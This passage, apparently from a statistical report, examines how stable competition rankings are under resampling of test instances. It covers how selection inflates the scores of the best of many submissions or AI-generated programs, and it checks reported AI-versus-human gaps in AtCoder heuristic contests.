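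Resamples cannot include a kind of failure that the hidden set lacks. A single observed failure helps only partly, because about 36% of resamples omit the failed instance and 26% include it at least twice, which makes the estimate depend heavily on that instance. The separate check of failure rates is therefore still necessary.

Resampling also cannot correct a generator that produces the wrong kind of instance. If AHC006's generator scatters restaurants evenly but real restaurants cluster in the city centre, a narrow rank interval applies only to evenly scattered restaurants. Fawcett and colleagues likewise do not expect a ranking to hold on markedly different instances. An analyst can partly explore this by varying the share of each kind of instance in the resamples, as Cormack did with easy and hard test cases. For example, if the order of the leaders reverses when large maps are twice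 as common, the ranking depends on the mix of map sizes. But changing the mix cannot show how programs would rank on a kind of map that the hidden set lacks.

The resampling should also follow how the organiser drew the instances. If the organiser fixed the number of small and large maps, every resample should contain the same number of each. If five instances share one city map, they should be drawn together, since they are not independent.

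### Reporting tied groups

Many organisers will want a short list of tied groups instead of a table of intervals. Fawcett and colleagues start with the solver that comes first in the most resamples and test every other solver against it. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the first solver fails to beat the other, and Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests. Solvers that are not significantly worse than the first join it in the top group. The analyst then removes this group and repeats the process with the rest.

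In the invented table, B comes first most often. A beats B in 41% of the resamples, so A joins the top group. C never beats B, so it forms a second group. C beats A in 32% of the resamples, so the data do not show that A is better than C, although the list "A and B, then C" suggests it. A fits equally well in a group with C, and starting from the bottom would put those two together, with B above them.

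The difficulty is the same as with shared prizes, because "not distinguishable" is not transitive. Mogstad and colleagues give a real example in their ranking of five areas of the United States by how well children from poorer families do as adults. The estimate for Jordan is so imprecise that Jordan cannot be distinguished from Gordon above it or Albany below it, but Gordon is significantly ahead of Albany. Their rank intervals are 2–4 for Gordon, 2–5 for Jordan and 4–5 for Albany.

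A standard way to show such overlaps is to give each entrant one or more letters, so that two entrants share a letter only if the test could not separate them. In the invented contest, B would get the letter a, C would get b, and A would get both. With hundreds of entrants the letters become unreadable, so it is better to publish the rank intervals and a file of all the pairwise differences.

To award prizes, it may be enough to list every entrant who could plausibly be among the best. Mogstad and colleagues construct such a list for any number of top places. With 95% confidence, it contains every entrant who truly belongs in those places, though it may also contain others. In the invented contest, the list for first place would consist of A and B, and the list for the top two places would include all three entrants.

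## How stable published competition rankings are

Researchers have resampled the results of real competitions to see how much the official ranking depends on which test cases were drawn. Some winners stay first in almost every resample. In the main track of a large logic solver competition, however, the official winner came first in only 38% of the resamples, and 17 of the 29 entrants were statistically tied for first place.

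### Medals at a programming olympiad

Cormack analysed the 2005 International Olympiad in Informatics, where 295 school students wrote programs for six tasks. Each task had 20 or 24 test cases, for a total of 128. A program earned four or five points for each case it solved within the limits and nothing for the others. In every task, half of the cases were small and easy, and half were large and hard.

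Cormack drew 100 bootstrap samples from the test cases and ranked the students again on each. He expressed the ranks as standardized scores, which place each student on a bell curve according to the share of students ranked lower. A student in the middle of the ranking scores 0, and one ranked above 84% of the students scores 1. The typical error in these scores was 0.11, so a 95% interval extends about 0.22 on either side of a student's score.

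In the middle of the field, where scores are close together, this interval covers about 50 of the 295 places. For a student at the gold-medal cutoff, about 25th place, it runs from roughly 16th to 36th.

About a twelfth of the students win gold, the next sixth win silver, and the next quarter win bronze. The table shows how many students in each group had an interval that included a medal boundary.

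| Result | Includes the boundary above | Includes the boundary below |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | – | 35% |
| Silver | 25% | 40% |
| Bronze | 30% | 30% |
| No medal | 20% | – |

No interval included two boundaries, so about 58% of the medallists might have received a different medal, or none, with other test cases. Cormack's text gives the gold cutoff as a standardized score of 0.967, which would give gold to the top sixth of the field instead of the top twelfth. The percentages in the table fit the correct cutoff of 1.38, so the error probably didn't affect them.

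These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, not from the choice of tasks. Students earned either zero or full marks on the easy or hard half of a task 73% of the time, so different test cases for the same task would often have given the same result. Six new tasks could well have changed the ranking more. However, the intervals may be too wide in one respect, because the resamples apparently let the number of test cases from each task vary, while the real olympiad gave every task 100 points.

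Cormack also changed the mix of easy and hard cases. Using twice as many of one kind as of the other typically shifted a student's standardized score by 0.08, which is less than the error due to chance but still equals about nine places in the middle of the field and three or four near the gold cutoff. Removing either kind shifted scores by 0.29. Removing the easy cases made the ranking of the weakest students unreliable, and removing the hard ones did the same for the strongest. Cormack concluded that organisers should look for new kinds of test cases, including much easier ones, before adding more of the kinds they already have.

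### Deleting one instance

In a paper written in 2016 but not published until 2023, Fawcett and colleagues re-analysed 17 tracks from three competitions. Six were from the 2016 SAT Competition for logic solvers, eight from the 2015 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in images, and three from a 2014 competition for planning programs, which find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Each track had between 30 and 5,000 instances. In the ImageNet tracks, an "instance" was a whole category of images, so each score was already an average.

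They first deleted one instance at a time and recalculated the ranking. In 14 of the 17 tracks, at least one deletion changed the order, and in seven, at least one changed the top three. They then resampled the instances and sorted the entrants into statistically tied groups, using the procedure described above. The table compares the two measures for seven tracks, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

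| Track | Entrants | Instances | Deletions that change the order | Pairs of entrants left tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, main | 29 | 500 | 33% | 45% |
| SAT, application | 29 | 300 | 31% | 86% |
| SAT, agile | 26 | 5,000 | 0.6% | 9% |
| Planning, speed | 15 | 280 | 54% | 21% |
| Planning, plan quality | 20 | 280 | 16% | 10% |
| Planning, optimal plans only | 17 | 280 | 25% | 16% |
| ImageNet, localization | 62 | 1,000 | 42% | 2% |

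The two measures often give different results. In the ImageNet track, 42% of the deletions changed the order, but none changed the order of the top ten. A field of 62 has many neighbouring pairs, and a swap in any one of them counts as a change.

Exact ties also make a ranking look fragile. SAT solvers earn credit for each formula they solve, and three pairs of solvers in the main track's official top ten were tied. Deleting a formula that only one of two tied solvers solved breaks the tie, which counts as a change in the ranking.

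Conversely, a ranking can stay the same whichever instance is deleted and still have little support. In another SAT track, with 329 instances, no deletion changed the top three, yet resampling could not separate those three solvers. In the running example, again with invented numbers, suppose solver B leads A by an average of 0.5% over 100 instances, so its lead adds up to 50 percentage points. Deleting one instance reverses the order only if B's advantage there exceeds 50 points, which is ten times the standard deviation of the paired differences. B would almost certainly stay ahead after any single deletion, although its lead is only one standard error and the p-value is 0.32. To check whether a lead is larger than chance would explain, an organiser should therefore resample the whole set.

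### Large tied groups

In the main SAT track, 16 of the 29 solvers came first in at least one of the 10,000 resamples. The official winner came first in 38% of them and the runner-up in 30%. In the application track, the published counts imply that 27 of the 29 solvers tied for first. The agile track, with 5,000 instances, had a single winner and a four-way tie for second.

Fawcett and colleagues consider the official winner's lead in the main track too small to support conclusions about other formulas from the same distribution, though they don't argue that the track should have awarded 17 gold medals.

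Their method is meant to keep the familywise error rate at 5% for each tied group. They acknowledge that it does not control the error over the whole sequence of groups, so the chance of placing some solver too low grows with the number of groups. They accept more false ties to get fewer wrongful demotions, since a demoted entrant can lose a podium place.

Even for the first group, the 5% limit is too optimistic, because the method uses the scores to choose its reference solver. If ten solvers are equally good and have independent, bell-shaped errors of equal spread, the chance of wrongly excluding at least one from the top group is about 25%. Correcting for all pairs would fix this and make the tied groups even larger. The paper's description of Holm's procedure also contains a reversed inequality, which would affect anyone implementing the method from it.

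In several tracks, the method put a solver in a better group than one that had officially finished ahead of it. Fawcett and colleagues consider such reversals a problem with the official ranking, but they can also arise because some gaps are measured less precisely than others. Suppose the leader beats solver B by 1.0% with a standard error of 0.4%, and solver C by 1.2% with a standard error of 0.8% (invented figures). B is significantly worse than the leader and drops out of the top group, while C stays in it only because its gap is less certain, so C's better group is not evidence that C is better than B.

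The stability of a ranking also depends on how the problems are resampled. The planning competition used 20 problems from each of 14 domains, so Fawcett and colleagues drew 20 problems per domain in every resample and found no reversals. When they ignored the domains, reversals appeared in two of the three planning tracks.

### Winners of medical imaging challenges

Medical imaging challenges often have far fewer test cases. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 challenges with 549 tasks and found a median of 20 test cases per task.

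Researchers obtained the scores on individual test cases for 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline structures in medical images. For each task, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases and checked whether the original winner stayed first. With the most common measure, which scores the overlap between the program's outline and a reference outline from 0 to 1, the winner was stable in only 21% of the tasks. With the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the two outlines, the winner was stable in 11%. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first if a single test case had been deleted.

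The 21% figure sounds worse than it is if "stable" means that the winner came first in all 1,000 resamples, as it appears to. A program that leads the runner-up by three standard errors loses about one resample in 700, so it would fail this test about 74% of the time even though its lead is clearly significant. Maier-Hein and colleagues also report that, in a typical task, 15% of the other teams came first in at least 1% of the resamples. This figure is more informative because it excludes teams that won only a few times.

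A ranking alone doesn't show how stable it is. In *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) simulated two contests between five programs on 50 test cases. Both contests produced the same ranking, although the programs' scores never overlapped in one, while in the other all the scores came from the same distribution and differed only by chance.

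Wiesenfarth and colleagues also resampled the results of a real challenge with 19 programs. In a task with many test cases, the winner came first in every resample, although another program occasionally tied with it. In a task with only ten test cases, one program's 95% interval ran from 4th to 13th place, and every program came first at least once. This last result is partly due to the ranking rule, which counted each program's statistically significant wins and put all 19 programs in joint first place in at least 13 of the 1,000 resamples. The researchers caution against relying on the bootstrap with so few test cases.

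The contrast between the two tasks cannot be attributed to the number of test cases alone, because most programs had almost perfect scores in the small task, so their scores were also closer together.

Some medical challenges have very stable rankings. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* reports that the winner of a contest to outline a tumour and part of the inner ear came first in all 1,000 resamples. At least three-quarters of the resamples reproduced the entire official order.

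### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule could affect rankings as much as the choice of test cases. In one task, the program that came last of ten under the ordinary Hausdorff distance came first under a variant less sensitive to extreme errors.

The winner was also more stable when they averaged each program's scores than when they took the median. For bell-shaped data, a median needs about 57% more observations than an average to be equally precise, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging the scores and then ranking the programs was more stable than ranking the programs on each test case and averaging the ranks.

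Optimization contests that add up points already use the more stable method in both respects. A contest that ranks entrants on every instance, as AHC025 did, might need more instances to produce an equally stable winner. This inference is uncertain because the comparison used overlap scores, which cannot exceed 1. Raw optimization scores have no such limit, and if a few instances with very large scores dominate the total, ranks could well be more stable than sums. A scoring rule also needs to measure the right thing, which stability does not guarantee.

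Several challenges left missing results out of the average, so a team could improve its score by withholding its failures. Maier-Hein and colleagues simulated this by removing each program's results with an overlap below 0.5. Of the 419 programs that had not won, 25% would have come first by doing this. An optimization contest can prevent this by giving zero points for a failed instance.

### Which rankings are unstable

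In these studies, a ranking is unstable when the gaps between entrants are small compared with the standard error. The number of instances affects only the standard error, so it predicts stability poorly on its own. The SAT application track had 300 instances and 86% of its pairs were tied, while the planning track for plan quality had 280 instances and only 10% of its pairs were tied.

More instances of the same kind still reduce the standard error. If the paired differences have the same spread, the standard error with 3,000 instances is about 12 times smaller than with the 20 instances of a typical medical task. The frequency of unstable winners in medical imaging therefore cannot be used to estimate their frequency in long AtCoder contests.

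Rankings of larger fields tend to be less stable because more pairs of entrants could swap places and more entrants are usually close to the leader. With about 1,000 entrants, some changes in the middle of an AHC ranking are almost inevitable, even if the first few places are secure.

Fawcett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the final ranks of randomized solvers can also depend on their random seeds. When each solver runs once per instance, resampling the instances includes this variation, because each score depends on the seed used in that run.

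### From pass/fail tests to continuous scores

The olympiad and most SAT results come from tests that a program either passes or fails. As with the video questions, only the instances on which two solvers disagree help to separate them. If they disagreed on 10% of instances (an invented figure), the standard deviation of their paired differences would be about 32 percentage points, and detecting a gap of 0.5 percentage points with 80% power would take about 31,000 instances. The running example, whose standard deviation of 5% is also invented, needs 785 instances for the same gap and power.

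Continuous scores can separate close competitors with fewer instances, because two solvers usually differ at least a little on each one. Exact ties are also rare, so there is little reason to expect that deleting one instance would change the order of the leaders as often as in the SAT tracks.

The planning competition allows a rough comparison, since its three tracks had 280 instances each. In the plan-quality track, programs had 30 minutes per problem and earned points for the best plan they found, much as in an optimization contest. Fawcett and colleagues found that the winner came first in 84% of the resamples but was statistically tied with the runner-up. In the track that counted only optimal plans, a pass/fail test, first and second place were both clear. The entrants differed between tracks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, but it shows that continuous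 scores do not guarantee a clear winner.

Continuous scores also let one unusual instance contribute a large share of the total, a risk that pass/fail tests avoid by fixing the maximum points for each case. In the medical task with ten test cases, Wiesenfarth and colleagues noticed three cases on which the programs' scores differed widely. Ranking the programs by average score gave a considerably different order from ranking them by number of significant wins, and the researchers suspected that unusual cases were the cause.

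Something similar can happen in optimization if every strong solver finds the best possible answer on most instances. The ranking then depends on the remaining instances, and a hidden set of 1,000 may be only as informative as a much smaller one.

### AtCoder's contests

No published study seems to have resampled the scores of an AtCoder Heuristic Contest instance by instance. The data to do so may be available, since AtCoder's page for AHC040, a ten-day contest held in 2024, links to detailed official standings.

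With the scores on each instance of a long contest, an analyst could test stability without a bootstrap. The analyst could draw 100 of 3,000 final instances at random, rank the entrants on those, and compare the result with the ranking on the other 2,900. Repeating this many times would show how often the winner on 100 instances also wins on a much larger set. For two solvers with the invented gap of 0.5% and standard deviation of 5%, the two rankings would agree about 84% of the time. Organisers of similar contests could also use the same data to plan with a standard deviation measured on real contestants instead of an invented one.

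## Score inflation from choosing the best of many entries

When someone picks a program because it has the highest score, that score is probably too high. Each observed score is the program's true mean plus an error from the particular instances and runs. The program at the top of a long list is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky error that won't carry over to new instances. This *selection inflation* appears even when everyone follows the rules. In the running example, which uses invented numbers, the best of 1,000 equally good programs on 50 instances scores about 1.6% above its true mean, about three times the true gap of 0.5% between solvers A and B.

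### The expected maximum

Suppose k programs are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. With two programs, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors and an average size of √2 × √(2/π), or 1.13 standard errors. On average, the higher score is above the true mean by half of this, or 0.56 standard errors.

For larger k, the probability that all k errors are below x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This formula gives the distribution of the largest error, whose mean can be calculated numerically.

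The running example has a paired standard deviation of 5%, or a variance of 25. If both solvers contribute equally, each has independent noise with a variance of 12.5, or a standard deviation of about 3.5% per instance. The standard deviation of a solver's average score is then about 0.5% over 50 instances and 0.25% over 200.

| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation on 50 instances | Inflation on 200 instances |
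|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25% | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62% | 0.81% |

The calculation should include only the noise that differs between candidates. Instance difficulty affects all the scores together, so it doesn't change which program comes first and adds no inflation on average. Using the full standard deviation of each solver's scores, an invented 20%, would predict an inflation of 9.2% instead of 1.6%.

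*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula. It approximates the expected maximum for k candidates by √(2 ln k), which gives 3.72 for 1,000 candidates and 1.18 for two, and multiplies this by the standard error of the difference between a candidate and the starting version. That difference also includes the luck in the starting version's score, which is the same for every candidate. The formula gives 2.6% for the running example and is best used as an order-of-magnitude guide, as the paper intends.

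Their experiments show why a reported gain means little without the number of candidates behind it. GEPA and SkillOpt are programs that improve a language model's written instructions by trial and error. On a set of maths problems, both appeared to gain 6.0 points. GEPA had chosen among 3 candidates using 100 problems, while SkillOpt had made 20 comparisons using 50. In simulations without any true improvement, the best of 3 gained less than 4.9 points 95% of the time, but the best of 20 typically gained 6.2. On new problems, GEPA's gain was 4.4 points and SkillOpt's was 0.4. (The two gains use slightly different scoring formulas.)

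### Related programs and real differences

Versions of one program tend to be lucky on the same instances, so choosing among them adds less inflation than choosing among unrelated programs. Suppose the paired standard deviation between close variants is 1% (also an invented figure) instead of 5%. Picking the best of 1,000 variants on 50 instances then inflates the score by about 0.3%. If an agent first picks the best of ten unrelated programs and then the best of 990 variants of it, the total inflation is about 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. The two amounts add because the agent tests the variants on the same instances, so they share the first program's luck.

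Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation, because the top program then owes more of its lead to being better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true means also follow a bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the true means, e the independent noise in each average score, and m the expected maximum from the table, then

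inflation = m × e² / √(s² + e²).

The chosen program's true mean exceeds the average candidate's by m × s² / √(s² + e²). The next table applies both formulas to 1,000 candidates and 50 instances, with e = 0.5%.

| Spread of true means (s) | Inflation | True advantage of the chosen program | True advantage of the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.62% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 1.15% | 1.15% | 1.62% |
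| 1% | 0.72% | 2.90% | 3.24% |
| 2% | 0.39% | 6.29% | 6.48% |

The difference between the last two columns is the quality lost by choosing a program by its noisy score. When s is 0.5%, the chosen program is on average about 0.5% worse than the best one.

Real candidates rarely follow a bell curve. If 900 of 1,000 programs are too poor to come first even by luck, the inflation is close to that for 100 candidates. Hu and Tang also found that a few very poor candidates made the true means look more spread out than they were among the strong candidates, so the formula gave the scores too much weight.

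Hu and Tang measured score inflation in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher. When every choice used the same 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points above. Answers marked right or wrong are much noisier than the scores in the running example, so these figures don't transfer directly to optimization contests, but they confirm that inflation falls as the selection set grows.

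### Keeping the best submission or the last

A contest can score each entrant by their best submission on one hidden set, as AHC006 did, or run only their last submission on new instances, as AtCoder does in its long contests. Only the first rule lets the score inflation from choosing the best of many submissions affect the final ranking.

The number of attempts depends on the contest's length and the required wait between submissions. In the *Introduction to Heuristics Contest*, AtCoder kept the highest score on 50 cases and required a five-minute wait. A four-hour contest with that wait allows about 48 submissions. AHC004 had the same wait and lasted six hours, which allowed about 72. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* allowed about 120 in ten hours. AHC025 had a 30-minute wait but lasted 199 hours, which allowed almost 400.

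Under the best-submission rule, a contestant can gain points by submitting the same program repeatedly. In the invented pilot, solver A's score had a run variance of 4, so rerunning it changes its average over 100 instances by about 0.2%. The best of 48 identical submissions would score about 0.45% above the program's true mean, which is nearly as large as the true gap between A and B. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because most contestants use their submissions to test improvements, and the early versions score too low to match the later ones.

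Under the last-submission rule, a contestant who trusts a lucky provisional score may still submit a worse program than one they had already written, but that luck doesn't count in the final test. Contestants can reduce this risk by testing their programs on many instances from the public generator.

Under the last-submission rule, the organiser has to pay for a second test, contestants have to wait for the result, and someone who submits a faulty program at the last minute has no earlier score to fall back on. AtCoder warns contestants to check which program they submit last. Letting them choose any earlier submission for the final test would avoid the last problem without adding inflation, provided they choose before seeing any final scores.

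New instances remove the inflation only if each contestant enters one program. If the organiser ran all 48 submissions on 3,000 new instances and kept the best score, inflation of up to 0.14% would return in the running example, and the test would take 48 times as much computing.

### Agents that choose among 1,000 programs

An AI agent can try far more programs on its own machine than it can submit to a contest. Imajuku and colleagues describe ALE-Agent, which writes about 1,000 programs for a problem. It runs each program on the same 50 local instances, which takes about 10 seconds with 13 running at once. It favours programs that produce valid answers on more instances, then those with higher scores. It then asks a language model for 30 new versions of the most promising program and repeats the process.

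If all 1,000 programs were equally good and unrelated, the best local score would be inflated by the 1.6% calculated above. For an agent that relied only on the five public instances in ALE-Bench's lite version, the inflation would be 5.1%. The true figure is probably lower because the programs descend from one another and differ in quality, but reusing the same 50 instances also lets the search adapt to them over many generations.

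The search never uses ALE-Bench's private instances, so choosing the best program does not inflate its private score. Other agents are tested similarly. The system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) selects a program on locally generated instances before submitting it to AtCoder, and *SEDIMA* (2026), which gives program-writing agents a memory of earlier attempts, never shows them private scores during the search. *From Search to Signal* (2026) takes only the program with the highest training score from each search of 2,000 model responses and evaluates it on a separate test.

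A clean final test cannot recover a better program that the agent discarded. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes another such agent, looked for these losses on the ten problems in ALE-Bench's lite version. The programs with the best public scores averaged 1923.5 on AtCoder's rating-like performance scale. Choosing the program with the highest private score from the five with the best public scores raised the average only to 1927.0, and the paper found no significant evidence of overfitting to the public cases.

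That suggests little was lost in choosing among those five. But they may have been near copies of one another, in which case a better program could have been further down the list. The comparison also doesn't measure inflation, which would require comparing the programs' public and private scores in the same units.

An inflated score doesn't always mean a poor choice. Hu and Tang gave GEPA a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations to improve instructions for classifying questions. When GEPA chose among candidates using 16 questions, the gain on those questions was 38.8 points, but the gain on new questions was 19.2. With 256 questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, yet the gain on new questions was still about 19. Scoring candidates on the larger set used so much of the budget that GEPA found only three.

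### The winner's inflated lead

Each program's final score on new instances is a fair estimate when taken separately. But picking the highest score as the winner's inflates that score again, this time through the choice among entrants. Suppose ten finalists are equally good and the final set has 100 instances. With the invented noise, the winner's score is on average 0.54% too high and 0.19% above the runner-up's. With 3,000 instances, these figures fall to 0.10% and 0.03%.

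The winner's lead is also inflated when one program really is better. In the running example, B's true mean is 0.5% above A's, and B wins 84% of contests on 100 instances. The winner's measured lead averages 0.58%, but its true lead averages 0.34%, because A wins the other 16% of contests with a true lead of −0.5%.

To estimate the winner's lead fairly, the organiser can run the winner and the runner-up on a new set of instances and report the difference, even if the runner-up does better. Averaging this difference with the original lead would keep half of the inflation if the two sets are the same size. If the organiser instead uses the second test to choose a new winner, the new lead is inflated too, though less so with a larger set.

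The best human score in a contest is inflated because it is the highest of many. An AI system that the analyst chose before the contest doesn't have this inflation in its final score, so comparing it with the top human slightly favours the human.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares four ways for an agent to choose among 1,000 programs. It assumes that the programs' true means have a standard deviation of 0.5% (an invented figure) and that testing a program on 50 instances takes 10 seconds, as for ALE-Agent. The true advantage is again relative to the average candidate.

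| Method | True advantage | Inflation of the last score | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on 50 instances | 1.15% | 1.15% | 2.8 hours |
| Choose on 100 instances | 1.32% | 0.66% | 5.6 hours |
| Choose on 50, then test the chosen program on 500 new ones | 1.15% | 0% | 2.8 hours |
| Choose ten on 50, then pick the best of them on 500 new ones | about 1.45% | about 0.1% | 3.1 hours |

Using more selection instances improves both the choice and the score estimate, but every candidate has to run on them. In this example, doubling them would take longer than a four-hour contest allows. Scoring the chosen program on a separate set takes less than two minutes and removes the inflation, but it doesn't change the choice. Re-testing the ten leaders on a second set takes about 17 minutes and recovers most of the quality lost in the first selection. An agent that also needs an unbiased score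 has to run its final choice on a third set.

Re-testing the ten leading entries on 3,000 new instances, at two seconds per run, takes about 17 core-hours and costs a contest organiser less than $2 at the price assumed earlier. The larger drawbacks are the delay and the need to announce in advance whether the re-test can change the ranking.

Someone with no spare instances could choose an entry using half of the existing set and confirm the choice on the other half. Hu and Tang tried this with 16 questions and found no benefit. Final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than without the split, with a standard error of 1.2. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions worked better. It took a tenth more computation and removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a typical estimate was still off by 5.7 points.

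*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate use of a separate set. The method freezes a shortlist of candidates, repeatedly splits the new instances into one part for choosing and one for scoring, and averages the results. By default, it weights the candidates instead of picking one, and a candidate that scores 5 percentage points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The result is therefore a score for a weighted mixture of the shortlist, which is of little use to a contestant who must submit one program.

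Generating fewer candidates also reduces inflation, but it lowers the chance of finding a better program. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) seems to support generating fewer. It compares ways to choose image transformations for training a neural network, using scores from a very short training run. In one setting, a brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the best average score after the short run and the worst after full training. The paper argues that language models avoid this problem by proposing only 10 to 270 candidates. In the bell-curve model above, however, extra candidates increase the inflation but never reduce the expected quality of the chosen one. The brute-force candidates may instead have been worse from the start, and the paper acknowledges that separating the two explanations would require a test on randomly drawn candidates.

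## Checking reported AI-versus-human gaps

Papers and news reports about AI systems in optimization contests usually give the AI system's total and the best human's total, but no scores on individual instances. An analyst can still do a rough check by calculating how much the two programs' scores would have to differ from instance to instance for chance to explain the gap, and judging whether that much variation is plausible. The human winner's 9.5% lead in the 2025 World Tour Finals passes this check easily, but a 65-point lead that an AI system later reached over the best human score in AHC039 does not. For AHC058, which ALE-Agent won, the published totals are not enough to tell whether chance could explain the gap.

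### The break-even standard deviation

A gap between two programs is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it stays significant only while the standard deviation of the paired differences is below

break-even standard deviation = observed gap × √n / 1.96.

If the actual paired standard deviation is larger than the break-even value, a test cannot distinguish the gap from chance. In the running example, which uses invented numbers, the gap is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 5%. On 100 instances the break-even value is 2.6%, so the gap is not significant. On 785 instances the break-even value rises to 7.1%, and the same gap is significant.

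With ten instances, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96. If a few instances dominate the total, n should be the effective number of instances. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents and human contestants improve their programs over time, describes such a case. When the researchers re-judged 1,221 submissions to AHC031, a few instances with costs near zero dominated the scores and made the contestants look closer together than they were.

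An analyst who doesn't know n can work with the totals directly. The gap is significant if the standard error of the difference between the two totals is less than the gap divided by 1.96. For a lead of 65 points, this limit is 33 points.

Choosing a plausible standard deviation is harder. If both programs are public, the analyst can submit each several times to the same hidden instances and measure how much the totals vary. This variation gives a lower limit on the standard deviation, because it captures only solver randomness.

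A contest that publishes provisional and final totals for the same programs allows a direct estimate. Suppose that the gap between two programs is d₁ on n₁ provisional instances and d₂ on n₂ new final ones. Then

estimated standard deviation = |d₁ − d₂| / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

If a lead of 1.2% on 100 provisional instances shrinks to 0.4% on 2,000 final ones (invented numbers), the estimated standard deviation of the per-instance gap is 7.8%. An estimate from one pair of programs is very rough. A better one is the square root of the average squared estimate across many pairs of leading programs. The result will be too high if contestants tuned their programs to the provisional instances, because part of the change in the gap then comes from tuning that doesn't carry over to the final instances, rather than from chance.

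### AHC039

AHC039 was a four-hour contest held on 10 November 2024. Contestants wrote programs that draw a closed net of horizontal and vertical edges on a map. The net should enclose as many target points as possible while leaving out points that carry a penalty. The best human program scored 566,997.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports a score of 567,062 for TTT-Discover, a system that continues to train a language model while it works on a single problem. It also reports 558,026 for ShinkaEvolve and 550,647 for ALE-Agent. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a secondary table, lists TTT-Discover at 567,057, five points lower than the original paper. *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTES, a framework that combines parallel attempts with repeated feedback, and Wizwand's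 table lists it at 567,503. The discrepancy over TTT-Discover is a reason to treat the SimpleTES figure as provisional, although an error of a few points would not matter here.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much higher score of 577,217 for a coding agent that plans its own search. In the same paper, a rival system, CORAL, used the same language model and $100 budget and scored 566,654, slightly less than the best human.

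The main uncertainty is the number of official instances, which is probably between 50 and 300, the range that Imajuku and colleagues report. For AHC039, 150 is a plausible figure, and the TTT-Discover team also used 150 local instances to choose its program. The last three columns of the table give the break-even standard deviation for 50, 150 and 300 instances.

| System | Score | Gap to the best human | n = 50 | n = 150 | n = 300 |
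|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 577,217 | +1.80% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | +0.089% | 0.32% | 0.56% | 0.79% |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | +0.011% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| CORAL | 566,654 | −0.060% | 0.22% | 0.38% | 0.53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | −1.58% | 5.7% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | −2.88% | 10.4% | 18.0% | 25.5% |

None of these set sizes is large enough to resolve TTT-Discover's 0.07% lead. The best human program averaged about 3,780 points per instance over 150 instances, so the lead is less than three points per instance. It would be significant only if the two programs scored within three points of each other on most instances. TTT-Discover's program uses simulated annealing, so two runs of it might differ by more than that.

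The SimpleTES lead can be distinguished from chance only if the standard deviation of the paired score differences is below 0.56%, or about 21 points per instance. Two independently written programs probably differ by more than that on a typical map, which would put the lead within chance. But nobody has published the paired standard deviation, so this can't be settled from public data.

AgentDiscover's lead could be chance only if the standard deviation of the difference between the two programs' scores on each instance exceeded 11%. They would then differ by more than 400 points on about a third of the instances, which seems too much for two strong programs that average around 3,800, so the gap is probably real. Farahbakhsh and colleagues caution that each of their results comes from a single run and that readers should not rely on small margins, but a 1.8% lead is not small for this contest,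 where the best human also finished 1.8% ahead of the second.

The same check applies to claims about lower places. ShinkaEvolve's score would have placed second, 814 points ahead of the next human, and ALE-Agent's would have placed fifth, 901 points ahead. With 150 instances, these leads break even at 0.9% and 1.0%, so either program might have finished a place lower on another draw of instances.

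The smallest gaps are also in doubt because the AI systems' programs ran on AtCoder's judge more than a year after the contest. Every program had two seconds per instance, but if AtCoder had changed its machines or compilers in the meantime, the same program could complete more search steps, and even a minor speed-up might add 65 points.

Anyone with a computer could resolve most of the uncertainty about these gaps. AtCoder publishes the instance generator, the TTT-Discover program is public, and *When Agents Slow Down* shows that researchers can obtain and rerun the leading contestants' programs. If the paired standard deviation were 1% (an invented figure), detecting a true gap of 0.011% with 80% power would take about 60,000 instances, or 33 hours of computing per program on one core. Detecting a gap of 0.089% would take about 990 instances, or 33 minutes.

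### Scores achieved after the contest

None of the programs in the table competed in AHC039, so saying that one "would have placed first" compares work done under different conditions. The human contestants had four hours. TTT-Discover started from an ALE-Agent program that would already have placed fifth, and its standard training runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts each. AgentDiscover could work for up to 16 hours per session, and its instructions included a target score to beat, while the contestants in 2024 didn't know in advance which score would win.

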